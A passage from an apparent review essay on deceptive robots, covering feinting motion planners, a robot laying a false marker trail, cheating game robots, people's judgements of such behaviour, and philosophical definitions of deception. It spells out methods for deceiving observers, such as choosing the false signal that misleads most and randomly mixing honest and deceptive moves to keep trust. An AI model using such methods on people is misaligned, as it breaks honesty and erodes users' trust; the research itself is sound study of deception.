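Seven of the twelve players thought the robot had deceived them on purpose, and five did not. Three of those five explained the movement by how the arm was built, for example by saying it had to stretch out in that direction. The other two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and that the robot had not worked it out by reasoning about what the players would infer. The players also trusted the robot less afterwards.

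All twelve people saw the same movement, which the planner had computed from a model of what an observer would infer. The three who blamed the arm were therefore wrong about why it moved as it did. Their answers show that a robot can mislead people by moving without their noticing the intent to mislead, which is harder to hide in a false statement. Twelve people are too few to show how common this reaction is.

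### Repeating the trick

A robot that always pretends to go to the wrong bottle soon becomes easy to read. With only two goals, the observer just has to pick the other one. Dragan and colleagues treat this as a game. The robot can point to the true goal or the false one by its movement, and the observer can trust the movement or distrust it. The robot wins a point when the observer guesses wrong and loses one when the observer guesses right. Its best strategy is to choose between the two kinds of movement at random, half the time each, so that neither trusting nor distrusting gives the observer an advantage. (Dragan and colleagues call the two choices "lie" and "be truthful", using "lie" more loosely than the traditional definition does.)

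In a test of this, 51 people each watched the disc make six trips. Each time, they guessed its goal at the midpoint and then saw where it went. One group always saw exaggerating paths, and another always saw ambiguous ones. A third group saw an exaggerating path first and then a random mixture of exaggerating and honest paths. The honest paths made the true goal especially clear.

In the first round, the exaggerating path fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40% of its viewers. By the sixth round, the exaggerating path had become much less effective, and the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people. Over all six rounds, the mixture fooled people significantly more often than either other strategy. Its honest trips seem to have kept people trusting the movement, so that they were more often wrong when it pointed to the decoy.

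The result for exaggeration is the clearest case of a path that deceives the planner's modelled observer but not a real person. The planner could produce a path in the sixth round that was as good by its own standard as the earlier ones, because the modelled observer began every round treating the two goals as equally likely, whereas the real observers had already watched five trips.

The 40% for the ambiguous path doesn't show that the path caused false beliefs, because someone who has no idea where the disc is going and must choose between two goals will be wrong about half the time. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications*, criticise the midpoint question for this reason. They had 60 participants watch a simulated robot over twenty rounds and continually move a slider to show which of two targets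 they expected. The robot used exaggerating, switching, ambiguous and direct paths, and sometimes turned back to the other target at the last moment. A program picked the path at random for half of the participants, and for the other half it made any path it had just used less likely to come up again.

The two methods did about equally well for the first four rounds. After that, people's sliders were significantly further from the true target with the program that avoided repetition. Everyone in that group said, when asked, that the robot's movements were intentional, whereas five of the twelve players in the bottle game did not think so after one deceptive round. Twenty deceptive rounds may be harder to dismiss as unintentional than one, though the robot and the game were also different.

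The slider measure can't distinguish uncertainty from a false belief held for part of a round. Ayub and colleagues measure error as the average distance between the slider and the true target, from 0 to 1, and report averages between 0.47 and 0.57 for the twenty rounds. A participant who never touched the slider would score 0.5, because it starts in the middle. Someone who was certain of the wrong target for half of the round and certain of the right one for the rest could also score 0.5. Ayub and colleagues count both participants as deceived because they treat uncertainty about the true target as deception, but the difference matters to anyone who thinks deception requires a false belief.

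### A false trail

A robot's movement can also mislead someone who never sees it, by leaving traces. Robots at Georgia Tech did this in a hide-and-seek experiment, where knocked-over markers formed a false trail. Wagner and Arkin, who ran the experiment, define deception in *Acting Deceptively* (2011) as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", a definition they take from Bond and Robinson's work on how deception evolved. The definition doesn't require an intention, so it covers a grasshopper that looks like moss as well as a robot that plans a false trail.

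Wagner and Arkin give the robot two decisions. The first is whether to deceive, which it should do only if its interests conflict with the other party's and the outcome depends on what the other party does. A robot hiding from a searcher meets both conditions. The second decision is how to deceive. It works out which of the searcher's choices would be worst for the robot, predicts how each false signal it could send would change the searcher's view of the options, and sends the signal that would make that choice look least attractive.

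In the experiment, a small wheeled robot could hide in a left, centre or right corridor, and coloured markers stood along the way. It first drove to each corridor ten times to learn which markers it tended to knock over. On every trip to the centre, it knocked over the red marker and left the blue and green ones standing. To send a searcher to the centre, it could therefore drive towards it, knock over the red marker, and then change course.

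The seeking robot had made ten trips of its own to each corridor, and it used these to interpret what it found. On its trips to the centre, it had knocked over the red marker five times, the green one once and the blue one never. On trips to the left, it had knocked over the red marker once, the blue one seven times and the green one never. It had never hit the red marker on the way to the right. If it found only the red marker down, it could multiply the frequencies for each corridor:

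- Centre: 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Left: 0.1 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.03
- Right: 0

The centre's share of the total is 0.45 / 0.48, or about 94%, so the seeker would look there. The hider had chosen its signal using its own experience, but the seeker interpreted it using a different set of trips. The trick worked because the two sets were similar enough.

In 20 trials, the seeker went to the wrong corridor 15 times and found the hider 5 times. All five failures came from the hider's bad driving. In two of them, the hider meant to hit the red marker and missed, so nothing fell. In the other three, the hider accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away its location. The hider made mistakes in two further trials, but by luck the seeker still went the wrong way.

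All 13 trails that the hider laid correctly misled the seeker, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 attempts. This is better evidence than the seeker's 15 wrong choices in 20, which are unimpressive by themselves because a seeker picking corridors at random would make about 13.

Wagner and Arkin counted a deception as successful if the seeker searched the wrong corridor, so they included the two lucky trials in which the hider had failed to send its intended message. The problem is clearer in a computer simulation they ran beforehand, in which the hider could leave tracks, sounds or heat as false clues and seekers had different combinations of sensors. Seekers with no sensors could not detect any clue, yet they went wrong about 66% of the time by guessing. Wagner and Arkin recognise that this is the result to expect when deception fails, but their scoring does not distinguish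 a seeker that guessed wrong from one that fell for a clue. The hider's success rate rose from 78% when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors to 95% when it knew all of them.

Wagner told R&D World that the fallen markers were an attempt "to say, for example, that it was going to the right" (*Robots Capable of Deceptive Behavior*, 2010). The markers were natural signs, so the trail was false evidence rather than a false statement, though "say" is an ordinary way to describe it.

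### When the model and the observer disagree

A planner can fail to find a convincing path even if its model of the observer is accurate. In *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022) replaced gradual changes to a path with a method that finds the route scoring best overall on the planner's own measure. They showed 320 people part of a route through a grid with obstacles. People guessed the goal wrong ten times as often with this method's route as with the shortest one, and twice as often as with a route planned by Dragan and colleagues' method, which revealed its goal after about a quarter of the trip. In a second experiment, with 240 people and four possible goals, the two methods did not differ significantly in how often people's first guess was wrong, but the new method did better when people could also name a second choice.

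That second experiment included a simpler planner that first visits the decoy nearest to the true goal. On this map, its route was identical to the shortest path to the true goal, so an honest robot and a would-be deceiver would have made identical trips. An observer would see no difference between the trips and would presumably give the same answers about both. Anyone who calls only one of them deceptive must therefore be going by how the robot chose the route.

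Savas and colleagues also vary how efficiently the observer expects the robot to move. If the observer expects it to wander at random, no movement is evidence for any goal, so the planner takes the shortest path. A robot can therefore mislead by moving only if someone expects its movements to be directed at a goal. Planning such movements requires information about how much efficiency the observer expects, which Savas and colleagues assume the planner has.

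The model can also make the opposite error, classifying a path as honest when it misleads people. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), 69 participants watched parts of routes on maps with three or five possible destinations. Some routes were honest, and others came from planners that kept several destinations plausible or made moves that suited none of them. The participants knew that the robot might be hiding its destination. On honest routes, a computer observer that did not account for possible deception never rated a wrong destination above the true one, on average. The participants, however, tended to favour a wrong destination early in these routes. The study's explanation is that they expected a trick and so discounted the destination that the robot seemed to be approaching.

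On the traditional definition, the honest robot misled these people without deceiving them, because it wasn't trying to make them believe anything false. Ayub and colleagues planned to exploit the same reaction. They included the direct path among their robot's tricks because they expected people who had seen enough feints to distrust a robot going straight to its target. Their published averages combine all the paths, so they don't show how much the direct one contributed. But if the direct path works as they expected, a robot could deliberately deceive a wary person by moving exactly as an honest robot would.

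Three-quarters of the way along the deceptive routes, the computer observer had on average worked out the true destination, while the participants who had been warned still tended to favour a wrong one. They were slower to work out which route would be efficient, and they had little to gain from getting it right. The longest deceptive routes were more than four times the length of the honest ones, so a robot with little time might have had to do without deception.

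Recent planners handle more complicated situations, often with a simulated observer instead of a person. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans for several observers at once, each of whom sees only part of the route. The robot wants to inform some of them and mislead others. In one example, the robot sets off towards a decoy, and the observer, represented by a probability curve like those in the worked example, doesn't switch to the correct goal until almost the thirtieth time step. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) lets the decoy move. In simulations, with 500 runs for each setting, a robot that aims to be ambiguous follows the shifting line midway between the decoy and its true goal until it finally turns away from that line. These results show that a route would mislead an observer who reasons as the planner assumes, but people who have seen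 the trick before, or who expect one, often reason differently.

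## How people judge robots that mislead without words

Someone who misreads a robot's goal may blame a clumsy arm or decide that the robot meant to trick them. Experiments with cheating, spying and teasing robots suggest that this judgement depends a good deal on who gained from the behaviour and what the robot did next. Whether the robot used words may matter less, though very few of the experiments isolate the effect of words.

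### The wrong button

In the card game run by Heimann Saadon and colleagues, the robot adviser pressed the wrong button once. Of the 24 players who lost everything as a result, 16 thought the adviser had plotted with the dealer and 2 thought it had made a mistake. The researchers asked open questions, such as "What did you think of the robots?", and deliberately never asked whether the robots had colluded, so that players could just as easily treat the bad advice as an error.

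The other six players didn't discuss the robots' intentions, and neither did anyone in a second group of 24, whose adviser pressed the right button in every round.

One player said of the adviser, "I trusted him. I listened to him." The robot can't speak, but "listened" makes sense if she took the button press as a statement. If she did, her answer is weak evidence about deception without statements.

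The players could also judge the adviser by how the robots moved. In the earlier rounds, the adviser bobbed up and down when the player won, while the dealer sank as if disappointed. If a player ignored the advice and lost, the adviser sank. After the final round, the two robots turned towards each other and bobbed up and down together. Judging by its earlier behaviour, an adviser that had made an honest mistake would have sunk. "They were celebrating together, that I lost," one player said. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have suspected a plot from the wrong button alone. A third group, for whom the adviser pressed the wrong button and then sank, would have helped to answer that.

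In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues describe earlier research in which people tended to credit a robot with desires or plans when it seemed to let slip a quick glance at something that interested it. They propose deliberately giving deceptive robots cues like this that seem involuntary, so that people have a chance of noticing the deception.

The questionnaires in the card-game study add less evidence than the interviews. Players arranged three circles on a screen, one for themselves and one for each robot, to show how close the three were. Those who had received the wrong advice put the two robots nearer to each other, as one would expect if they suspected collusion. Heimann Saadon and colleagues report t(46) = 1.9 and p = .05 for this difference, but a two-sided test with that t gives a p of about .06, slightly above the usual threshold of .05. The same players rated the adviser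 as less warm, again with a reported p = .05, but the reported t of 1.8 gives about .08.

The effect on attitudes to robots in general was much clearer. The groups differed significantly (p < .001) on two of the three scales that measured negative attitudes. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 players who had received the wrong advice and discussed robots in general were negative about them, compared with 1 of 22 in the other group. However, the players who received the wrong advice had also just lost all their winnings, and the experiment had no comparison group that lost as much through an adviser's honest mistake.

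The study also had no condition in which the false advice failed to mislead. Only one player in each group tested the adviser's recommendation, and the wrong advice was designed to end in a loss. The interviews were therefore with people who believed they had fallen for a trick, and they can't show what those people would have said if they had seen through it.

### Cheating by word and by hand

Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati (2010) compared misleading words with misleading actions more directly. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) describe the experiment in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*. People played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that played fairly, announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its hand gesture to win. Players attributed more agency (roughly, making things happen on purpose) to the cheating robots than to the fair one, and the most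 to the robot that changed its gesture. One sign of how much agency they attributed to the robot was how much they talked to it.

*RoboLeaks* reports a similar contrast from research on games, in which players may judge deceptive actions deliberate but verbal deception unintentional. If so, people read a false announcement as a malfunction and a changed hand as intentional. One might expect the reverse from the bottle game, in which some players attributed a deceptive movement to the way the arm was built.

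A likely explanation is that one kind of cheating is easier to mistake for an error than the other. A robot that says "I win" after losing may have misread the player's hand or confused the rules. A robot that changes its losing hand to exactly the gesture that wins must have read the player's hand correctly and known what would beat it, so a fault is harder to believe. The arm's roundabout movement was easier to dismiss because its joints might have required it. If this explanation is right, people judge a behaviour by how well a fault would account for it, so a wordless action can be easier or harder to excuse than a false sentence.

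People don't always excuse robots that say false things. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie misstated how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable. A wrong count could easily be a malfunction, so the money at stake, or the robot's refusal to back down, may have made people less forgiving.

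A robot can cheat in these ways without deceiving anybody. When it changes its hand at rock-paper-scissors, the player sees the change and knows who would have won. The false announcement is more like an attempt to deceive, but it is unlikely to fool someone who can see both hands. These experiments are therefore evidence about when people think a robot acts on purpose, but they don't show that people would call the behaviour deception.

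### Who gains

Litoiu, Ullman, Kim and Scassellati (2015) kept the cheating but varied its result. As Yasuda and colleagues describe it, their robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie, or to turn a loss into a tie. Players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any of the other three cases, so an odd, badly timed hand movement evidently wasn't enough to produce this effect.

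Litoiu and colleagues took this as evidence that humans have a "cheating detector", which evolved to protect them from exploitation and makes them quick to see an agent behind a cheat. Yasuda and colleagues point out that the reason may be simpler, since people tend to blame bad outcomes on something outside themselves, and only the robot that cheated to win made the player lose. But a robot that turns its own loss into a tie also takes a win away from the player, so this explanation works only if missing out on a win doesn't feel bad enough to have the same effect.

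Yasuda and colleagues tested a third possibility, that any breach of social norms makes a robot seem more like an agent. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot, which an experimenter controlled from outside the room. The first two times the robot lost between rounds 11 and 20, it changed its hand and claimed the win, swore, insulted the player, or, in the control group, said it needed to stretch its hand.

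Nearly all the difference in how much people talked came from cheating. On average, players spoke 35% of their words in the two rounds when the robot cheated. The figure was 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 6.5% for stretching. If people talked equally in every round, two rounds out of 30 would account for 6.7%. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, whereas cheating was more likely to leave them angry, confused or surprised.

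In a questionnaire after the game, players also credited the cheating robot with more agency, and with more beliefs, intentions and desires, than the robot that stretched its hand. But the cheating robot did not differ significantly from the swearing or insulting robots on these measures, so the results don't rule out a similar but weaker effect of rudeness. The cheating robot said "Yes, I win!" after changing its hand, so its cheating was not wordless.

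The same concern with gain may help explain players' judgments in the card game, where the player lost coins to the dealer because of the wrong advice. If the adviser had pressed a wrong button in a round with nothing at stake, more players might have called it a mistake.

### What onlookers think of the cheat

In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), people judge a player after watching videos of the board game Battleship, in which two players try to hit each other's ships without seeing where they are. The player on the right, called Kevin, is either a man or a small humanoid robot. In one video Kevin plays fairly. In the other, he moves a ship out of the line of fire, unseen by his opponent, and then treats the opponent's shot as a miss.

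This is a better example of deception than the changed hand, because the opponent can't see the ship and has every reason to believe he missed. It also mixes the two methods. Moving the ship is a wordless act that tampers with the facts, and reporting a miss conveys the false result. An experiment on this cheat can't separate people's judgements of the two.

After exclusions, 179 people had watched both the fair and the dishonest video, 87 of them with a human Kevin and 92 with the robot. They rated him on scales from 1 to 7.

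| Average rating | Fair human | Cheating human | Fair robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating greatly reduced people's trust in the robot, almost as much as it did their trust in the man. But it made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the man slightly less intelligent. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people judged each player against their expectations of robots or humans, and that cheating is surprisingly clever for a robot.

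Cheating also raised the ratings for intentionality. The increase seemed larger for the man than for the robot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .09). Even the fair players scored about 5 out of 7, presumably because playing fairly is also intentional. The ratings therefore don't measure how far people thought Kevin intended to deceive, and Ullman and colleagues admit that the question may have confused people.

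They connect the increase with the philosopher Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call something intentional if it is immoral. This would matter for the other experiments too. If harm makes people see intention, some of the card players may have inferred a plan from how bad the result was rather than from evidence that the robots had one.

The card players also rated their adviser as less competent after the wrong advice, whereas Ullman's onlookers thought the cheating robot more intelligent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that the players were too upset to see anything good in the robot. The onlookers, who had lost nothing, could admire the trick. Some players may also have marked the adviser down simply because it had failed at its job of finding the ace, which would be consistent with seeing the wrong advice as a mistake. The players who talked about betrayal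 in the interviews may not have been the ones who gave low competence ratings.

### The cleaner that records

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 participants one of three short stories, based on Danaher's three types of robot deception, and asked them directly how deceptive the robot was. In one story, a robot carer tells an elderly woman that her dead husband is still alive. In another, a robot housekeeper in a rented home records people without their knowledge. In the third, a robot expresses pain while it helps a co-worker move a heavy object in a shop.

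Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to +100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100. They also said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| Story | Average deceptiveness | Average approval | Said nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the dead husband | 62.4 | +22.7 | 78.6% |
| Secret recording | 78.3 | −74.6 | 19.9% |
| Expressions of pain | 60.4 | −39.3 | 75.3% |

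People judged the secret recording significantly more deceptive than the other two behaviours, one of which was an outright lie, so they evidently don't reserve the word "deceptive" for false statements. The result also bears on the undisclosed microphone, which doesn't clearly count as deception on Danaher's definition because there may be no misleading signal. Rosero and colleagues suggest that the housekeeping robot's role misled people, since someone who lets in a cleaner expects it to clean. On that view, the robot's appearance and job were a signal even though it said nothing.

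But the stories differed in much more than whether the robot spoke. The lie was meant to be kind to Maria, while the recording invaded people's privacy mainly for someone else's benefit. When Rosero and colleagues asked how participants would justify what the robot did, 64 of those who read about Maria mentioned preventing harm and 34 sparing her feelings, while only 10 thought the lie could not be justified. Of those who read about the recording, 58 thought it could not be justified, and 38 offered one of the common justifications, such as preventing robberies or checking the quality of the cleaning. To isolate the effect of words, a study would have to keep the rented home and the recording the same, and have the robot tell some guests that it wasn't recording and say nothing to others.

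Participants rated their approval before they rated deceptiveness, so anger about the recording may have led some to call it more deceptive. But disapproval can't fully explain the deceptiveness ratings. Participants approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the expressions of pain, a difference of 62 points, yet rated the two about equally deceptive. People can apparently judge a robot deceptive and still think it did the right thing.

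Some people's ratings may also reflect something in the story other than the behaviour being studied. When asked which behaviour they had in mind, only about 60% of the people who read the recording story explicitly named the recording, compared with about 64% for the lie and about 72% for the expressions of pain. Some of the others may have meant the same behaviour but described it less clearly.

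Rosero and colleagues expected more people to be unsure whether the expressions of pain were deceptive, since philosophers disagree about cases like this. They found no significant difference between the stories in the number of "not sure" answers, and concluded that the question may divide ordinary people less than it divides researchers. That doesn't quite follow, because a group can be sharply divided even if everyone in it is certain, and the philosophers on either side of this dispute don't seem especially unsure. It would be better to compare how evenly the people who were sure split between yes and no.

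When asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, 111 people given the recording story named the owner or manager of the property, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, about three-quarters named nobody but the robot. Some people, then, see a silent robot as a tool through which somebody else deceives, which is how Esposito and colleagues think of all robot deception. Rosero and colleagues conclude that participants saw the recording as coming more from the designers than from the robot, but most of these participants blamed the owner. Naming the owner also didn't mean excusing the robot, because the question was about who else had been deceptive. People would naturally think of the owner, who was the one who would want the recording.

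### Tricks that people enjoy

Some people pay Turkish ice cream sellers to trick them. The seller holds out a cone on a long rod, pulls it away as the customer reaches for it, and hands it over after a few rounds. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone. They recruited 91 people but lost one person's data to an equipment failure, so they report results for 90. Each person received the cone once in the ordinary way and once with tricks, in random order, without having been told to expect tricks.

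The arm tracked the person's hand and went through five routines. In one, the cone hopped from side to side in wider and wider arcs. In another, it kept moving to the opposite side of a circle, so people chased it around when reaching straight across would have worked better. The routines lasted longer for some participants than for others.

People rated the handover with tricks as much more deceptive than the plain one, but also as more enjoyable and engaging. They thought the robot was somewhat more competent, but less reliable, ethical, transparent, benevolent and safe. The length of the routine did not significantly affect any of these ratings. People can evidently enjoy a trick while regarding it as deceptive and trusting the robot less.

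The single rating for deception covers several behaviours, though. A person who reaches for the cone because it seems to be on offer has formed a false belief about where it will be in a moment, and the robot's movement has caused that belief. But in the last routine, which Kim and colleagues call "dancing", the robot mainly waves the cone about where nobody can reach it. That is teasing, and it is hard to say what false belief it would cause. Kim and colleagues themselves classify only three of the five routines as involving misdirection. The ratings also don't show how people would judge a trick they were expecting, since the participants hadn't been warned. Some of them may have recognised the ice cream seller's routine, but others may have wondered why the robot wouldn't let go of the cone.

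In a competitive game, people have more reason to expect tricks. *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, by de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 78 people defended four towers against a wheeled robot that was trying to knock one down. A player could capture a tower by holding down its button for long enough, but had to leave it whenever the robot threatened another. The robot always went straight for the tower that gave it the best chance when it played a third of the players, but sometimes feinted against the rest. To feint, it chose the two most promising towers, pretended to attack the one the player would most want to defend, and then turned to the other. Sometimes it stayed midway between them until late, following a path much like the ambiguous ones in the motion-planning studies.

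Players who faced the feinting robot were far more likely to agree that "The robot did some feints", so they noticed what it was doing. They also reported having more fun. They were somewhat more inclined to agree that the robot wanted to win, although the difference was statistically significant for only one of the robot's two ways of feinting.

The feints also made the game harder. Most people beat the robot that never feinted, but one feinting version won about half its games and the other won most. Some of the extra fun, and some of the impression that the robot wanted to win, may have come from facing a better opponent. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the version without feints was too easy for some people. A faster robot that never feinted would have been a useful comparison.

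They asked people about feints, however, not deception. Feints are a normal part of football and boxing, and someone can agree that an opponent feinted without feeling deceived in a way they would complain about. De Oliveira and colleagues say that people won't blame a robot for deceiving them in a game like this, since it is only playing its part. By contrast, they think people would not in practice accept the robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors, just as people would exclude a human cheat.

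On the traditional definition, a feint that works is deception, because the robot intentionally gives the player a false belief about which tower it will attack. The definition in *RoboLeaks*, like Vrij's, adds that the deceiver must give no prior warning. If agreeing to play a competitive game counts as a warning, then on these definitions the ice cream robot deceives people but the feinting robot doesn't. That would be a strange result if it depended only on whether somebody had mentioned the tricks beforehand, because a player who knows that feints are allowed can still fall for one. It seems better to say that the feint deceives the player but doesn't wrong him. This would also fit Maria's case, in which people rated the robot as fairly deceptive but still approved of it.

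### What the review of sixteen studies covers

The systematic review by Esposito and colleagues covers experiments in which robots deceived people. Its main finding is that the effects vary widely. Deception can erode trust, but under some conditions it can also make people more engaged or help them perform better. The ice cream robot, which came later, both eroded trust and made people more engaged.

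The review by Esposito and colleagues includes only studies of how a robot's deliberately programmed deception affected people's thoughts, feelings or actions. It leaves out deception that was accidental or that emerged without anyone designing it. Researchers also had to have tested the effects on the same people the robot deceived, not on participants judging an imaginary case involving somebody else. That rule would exclude Rosero's stories about Maria and the cleaning robot and Kneer's story about the hotel receptionist. The review also excludes robots that deceive only other robots, as in the hide-and-seek experiment, and programs without a body, such as chatbots.

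The review by Esposito and colleagues accepted only studies whose authors already described the robot's behaviour as deceptive. This suits its purpose of examining what deception does to victims, but makes the review less useful for finding out what people call deception. A study could count as one of deception even if a participant thought the robot had simply malfunctioned. The review sorts studies with a framework that builds on the taxonomies of Danaher and of Shim and Arkin, and on the distinction between hiding what is true and showing what is false. The framework doesn't separate words from actions, so a spoken lie and a misleading gesture can end up in the same category.

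The choice of search terms may also have led Esposito and colleagues to miss some relevant work. In January and March 2024, they searched two databases for papers that combined "deception" with "robot" or "robotic". Researchers who study much the same behaviour often call it cheating, as Yasuda and colleagues do.

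## Whether a failed attempt is deception

Suppose the robot with the parcel parks across the south door, but the visitor sees through the trick and walks north. On the traditional definition, the robot tried to deceive him but failed. Some writers would call this deception anyway, and a regulator might ask only whether the trick was likely to work. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what one has to find out before calling a machine's behaviour deception. One might need to know what the visitor believed, what the robot was trying to do, or how people usually react to such behaviour.

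### Deceiving as an achievement

The case for requiring success starts from the meaning of the verb. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle lists "deceive" with "win", "cure", "solve", "find" and "persuade" as verbs of success. He contrasts them with verbs that describe only the work, such as "treat". Someone who uses a success verb claims that something is the case beyond what the agent did. A doctor cures a patient only if the patient gets well, and by the same reasoning a robot deceives a visitor only if the visitor ends up with a false belief.

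Ryle's evidence is that some combinations of words make no sense. A treatment can be unsuccessful, but "unsuccessful cure" contradicts itself. Similarly, someone can aim at a target in vain but not hit it in vain. "The robot deceived the visitor, who saw through it at once" seems wrong in the same way. However, Ryle gives no separate argument about "deceive", and the verb isn't like his other examples in every respect. He says that words like "carefully" do not go with "discover" or "arrive", yet a robot can carefully deceive someone.

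People also borrow success verbs to describe attempts they expect to succeed. A commentator may say from the start of a race that a runner is winning, even though the runner goes on to lose. A guard watching the robot on a monitor might likewise say "It's deceiving him", and take this back when the visitor turns north. Taking it back suggests that the guard was talking about the result.

"Lie" is different because a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who finds it very odd to think that whether someone lies depends on how persuasive they are or how gullible the listener is. Some verbs for wordless tricks are similar. A boxer who feints without fooling his opponent has still feinted, and a card player whose bluff fails has still bluffed.

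### What each definition requires

Mahon's encyclopedia entry goes through a series of definitions of deceiving, most of which answer an objection to an earlier one. The first five, D1 to D5, differ in the result they require.

| Definition | What is distinctive about it | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, and knows or believes that it is false | A new false belief |
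| D2 | The deceiver need not think the belief false, as long as he doesn't think it true | A new false belief |
| D3 | Preserving a false belief counts as well as creating one | A new or retained false belief |
| D4 | The target must hold the belief because of evidence that the deceiver produced | A new or retained false belief, based on that evidence |
| D5 | Removing or preventing a true belief counts too | A new or retained false belief, or the loss or lack of a true one |

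D2 covers deceivers who have no opinion on the matter. In one of Mahon's examples, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. A robot whose records had been wiped might park across the south door just to get rid of the visitor. If the visitor wrongly concluded that the parcel was in the south room, the robot would have deceived him on D2 but not on D1. The two definitions differ about the deceiver's state of mind, but both require that the deceived person end up with a false belief.

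Retaining a belief is harder to check than gaining one, because the target may seem no different afterwards. Chisholm and Feehan say that the target would have given up the false belief "but for the act" of the deceiver. Mahon adds that it may be enough if the target would have been more likely to give it up without the act. So to apply D3, we must work out what the visitor would have believed if the robot had stayed away.

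The results D5 adds are those involved in concealment, which many philosophers would not count as deception. The entry gives two more definitions, one that includes letting these results happen and another that drops the requirement of intention. Both still require a result, and an attempt alone is not deception under any of the seven definitions.

### Ways to fail

An attempt to deceive can fail in different ways. In each row of the next table, the robot tries to make the visitor believe that the parcel is in the south room. Mahon words most of his definitions for people, so the table treats the robot as a possible deceiver, though treating its engineer as the deceiver instead would not change the answers.

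| What happens | Deceived on D1 or D2? | On D3 or D4? | On D5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel jams before the robot reaches the south door | No | No | No |
| The robot parks there, but the visitor is looking at his phone and never notices | No | No | No |
| The visitor notices, sees through the trick and walks north | No | No | No |
| The visitor knew that the parcel was in the north room, and is now unsure | No | No | Yes |
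| The visitor already thought that it was in the south room, and would have changed his mind if he hadn't seen the robot | No | Yes | Yes |
| The visitor comes to believe that it is in the south room, but somebody has moved it there | No | No | No |
| The visitor comes to believe that it is in the south room, but goes home without looking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The jammed wheel and the unnoticed robot get the same answers, but they fail at different points. The robot with the jammed wheel never produces its false evidence, as when the hiding robot at Georgia Tech missed the marker it meant to knock over. The unnoticed robot does produce the evidence, but nobody takes it in. This difference can matter for lies. Suppose the robot says "The parcel is in the south room" to a visitor who is wearing headphones. It seems to have met the traditional conditions for lying, because it made the statement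 to him and meant him to believe it. On Simpson's account, the robot only intended to lie, because the visitor never took in the statement. Neither account implies that the robot deceived him.

A person who suspects a trick can be misled by that suspicion. If the robot expects the visitor to be suspicious, it might park across the north door, where the parcel really is, and rely on him to take this as a feint and go south. This would be a double bluff, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel truthfully says that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim already knows this, so he concludes that Pavel said it to make him think of Minsk instead, and calls him a liar. If Trofim is right about the motive, Pavel tried to deceive him. But on the traditional definitions Pavel neither lied nor deceived anyone, because his statement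 and Trofim's belief are both true.

Only D5 counts the visitor who is left unsure as deceived, because he has lost a true belief but hasn't accepted a false one. A robot that stays midway between two goals aims for roughly this outcome, so leaving someone unsure is a failure only if the robot was aiming for something else.

When somebody has moved the parcel, the case has the same structure as Sartre's story "The Wall". The robot's records are out of date, and the belief it gives the visitor happens to be true. D1 to D5 all imply that it hasn't deceived him about where the parcel is. Simpson instead judges intentional deception by the deceiver's view of the facts. He imagines someone who thinks the earth is round and persuades another person that it is flat. Even if the earth turned out to be flat, he says, the persuader would have succeeded in a project of intentional deception.

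The two views are closer than they look, because a trick usually involves more than one belief. Mahon says only that Ibbieta did not deceive his interrogators *about the whereabouts of Gris*. They presumably also believed, falsely, that he was telling them what he thought. Likewise, the visitor who sees the robot across the south door is right about the parcel, but he may believe that the robot is guarding it when the robot is there as a decoy. If the robot meant him to believe that, then under D1 we can say it deceived him about what it was doing. So before asking whether an attempt succeeded, we need to say which belief it was meant to produce.

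The last row counts as deception on every definition, because the definitions all concern what people believe and not what they do with those beliefs. The robot failed only to cause a wasted search, which was its goal. Here it does make sense to say that the robot deceived the visitor in vain, since it gained nothing by deceiving him. Experiments that record only behaviour would miss this case. They could also wrongly count someone as deceived when he went to the south room because a colleague had told him to. The hide-and-seek experiment made a similar mistake when it scored wrong turns the seeker made by chance as successful deception.

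### When the attempt is enough

On the opposing view, an agent that tries to mislead someone has engaged in deception whether or not the attempt succeeds. Vrij's broad definition of lying, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expressly includes "unsuccessful" attempts. For anyone who thinks lying and intentionally deceiving are the same, this view follows easily, because a disbelieved lie is still a lie. Those who think they differ need other reasons to accept it.

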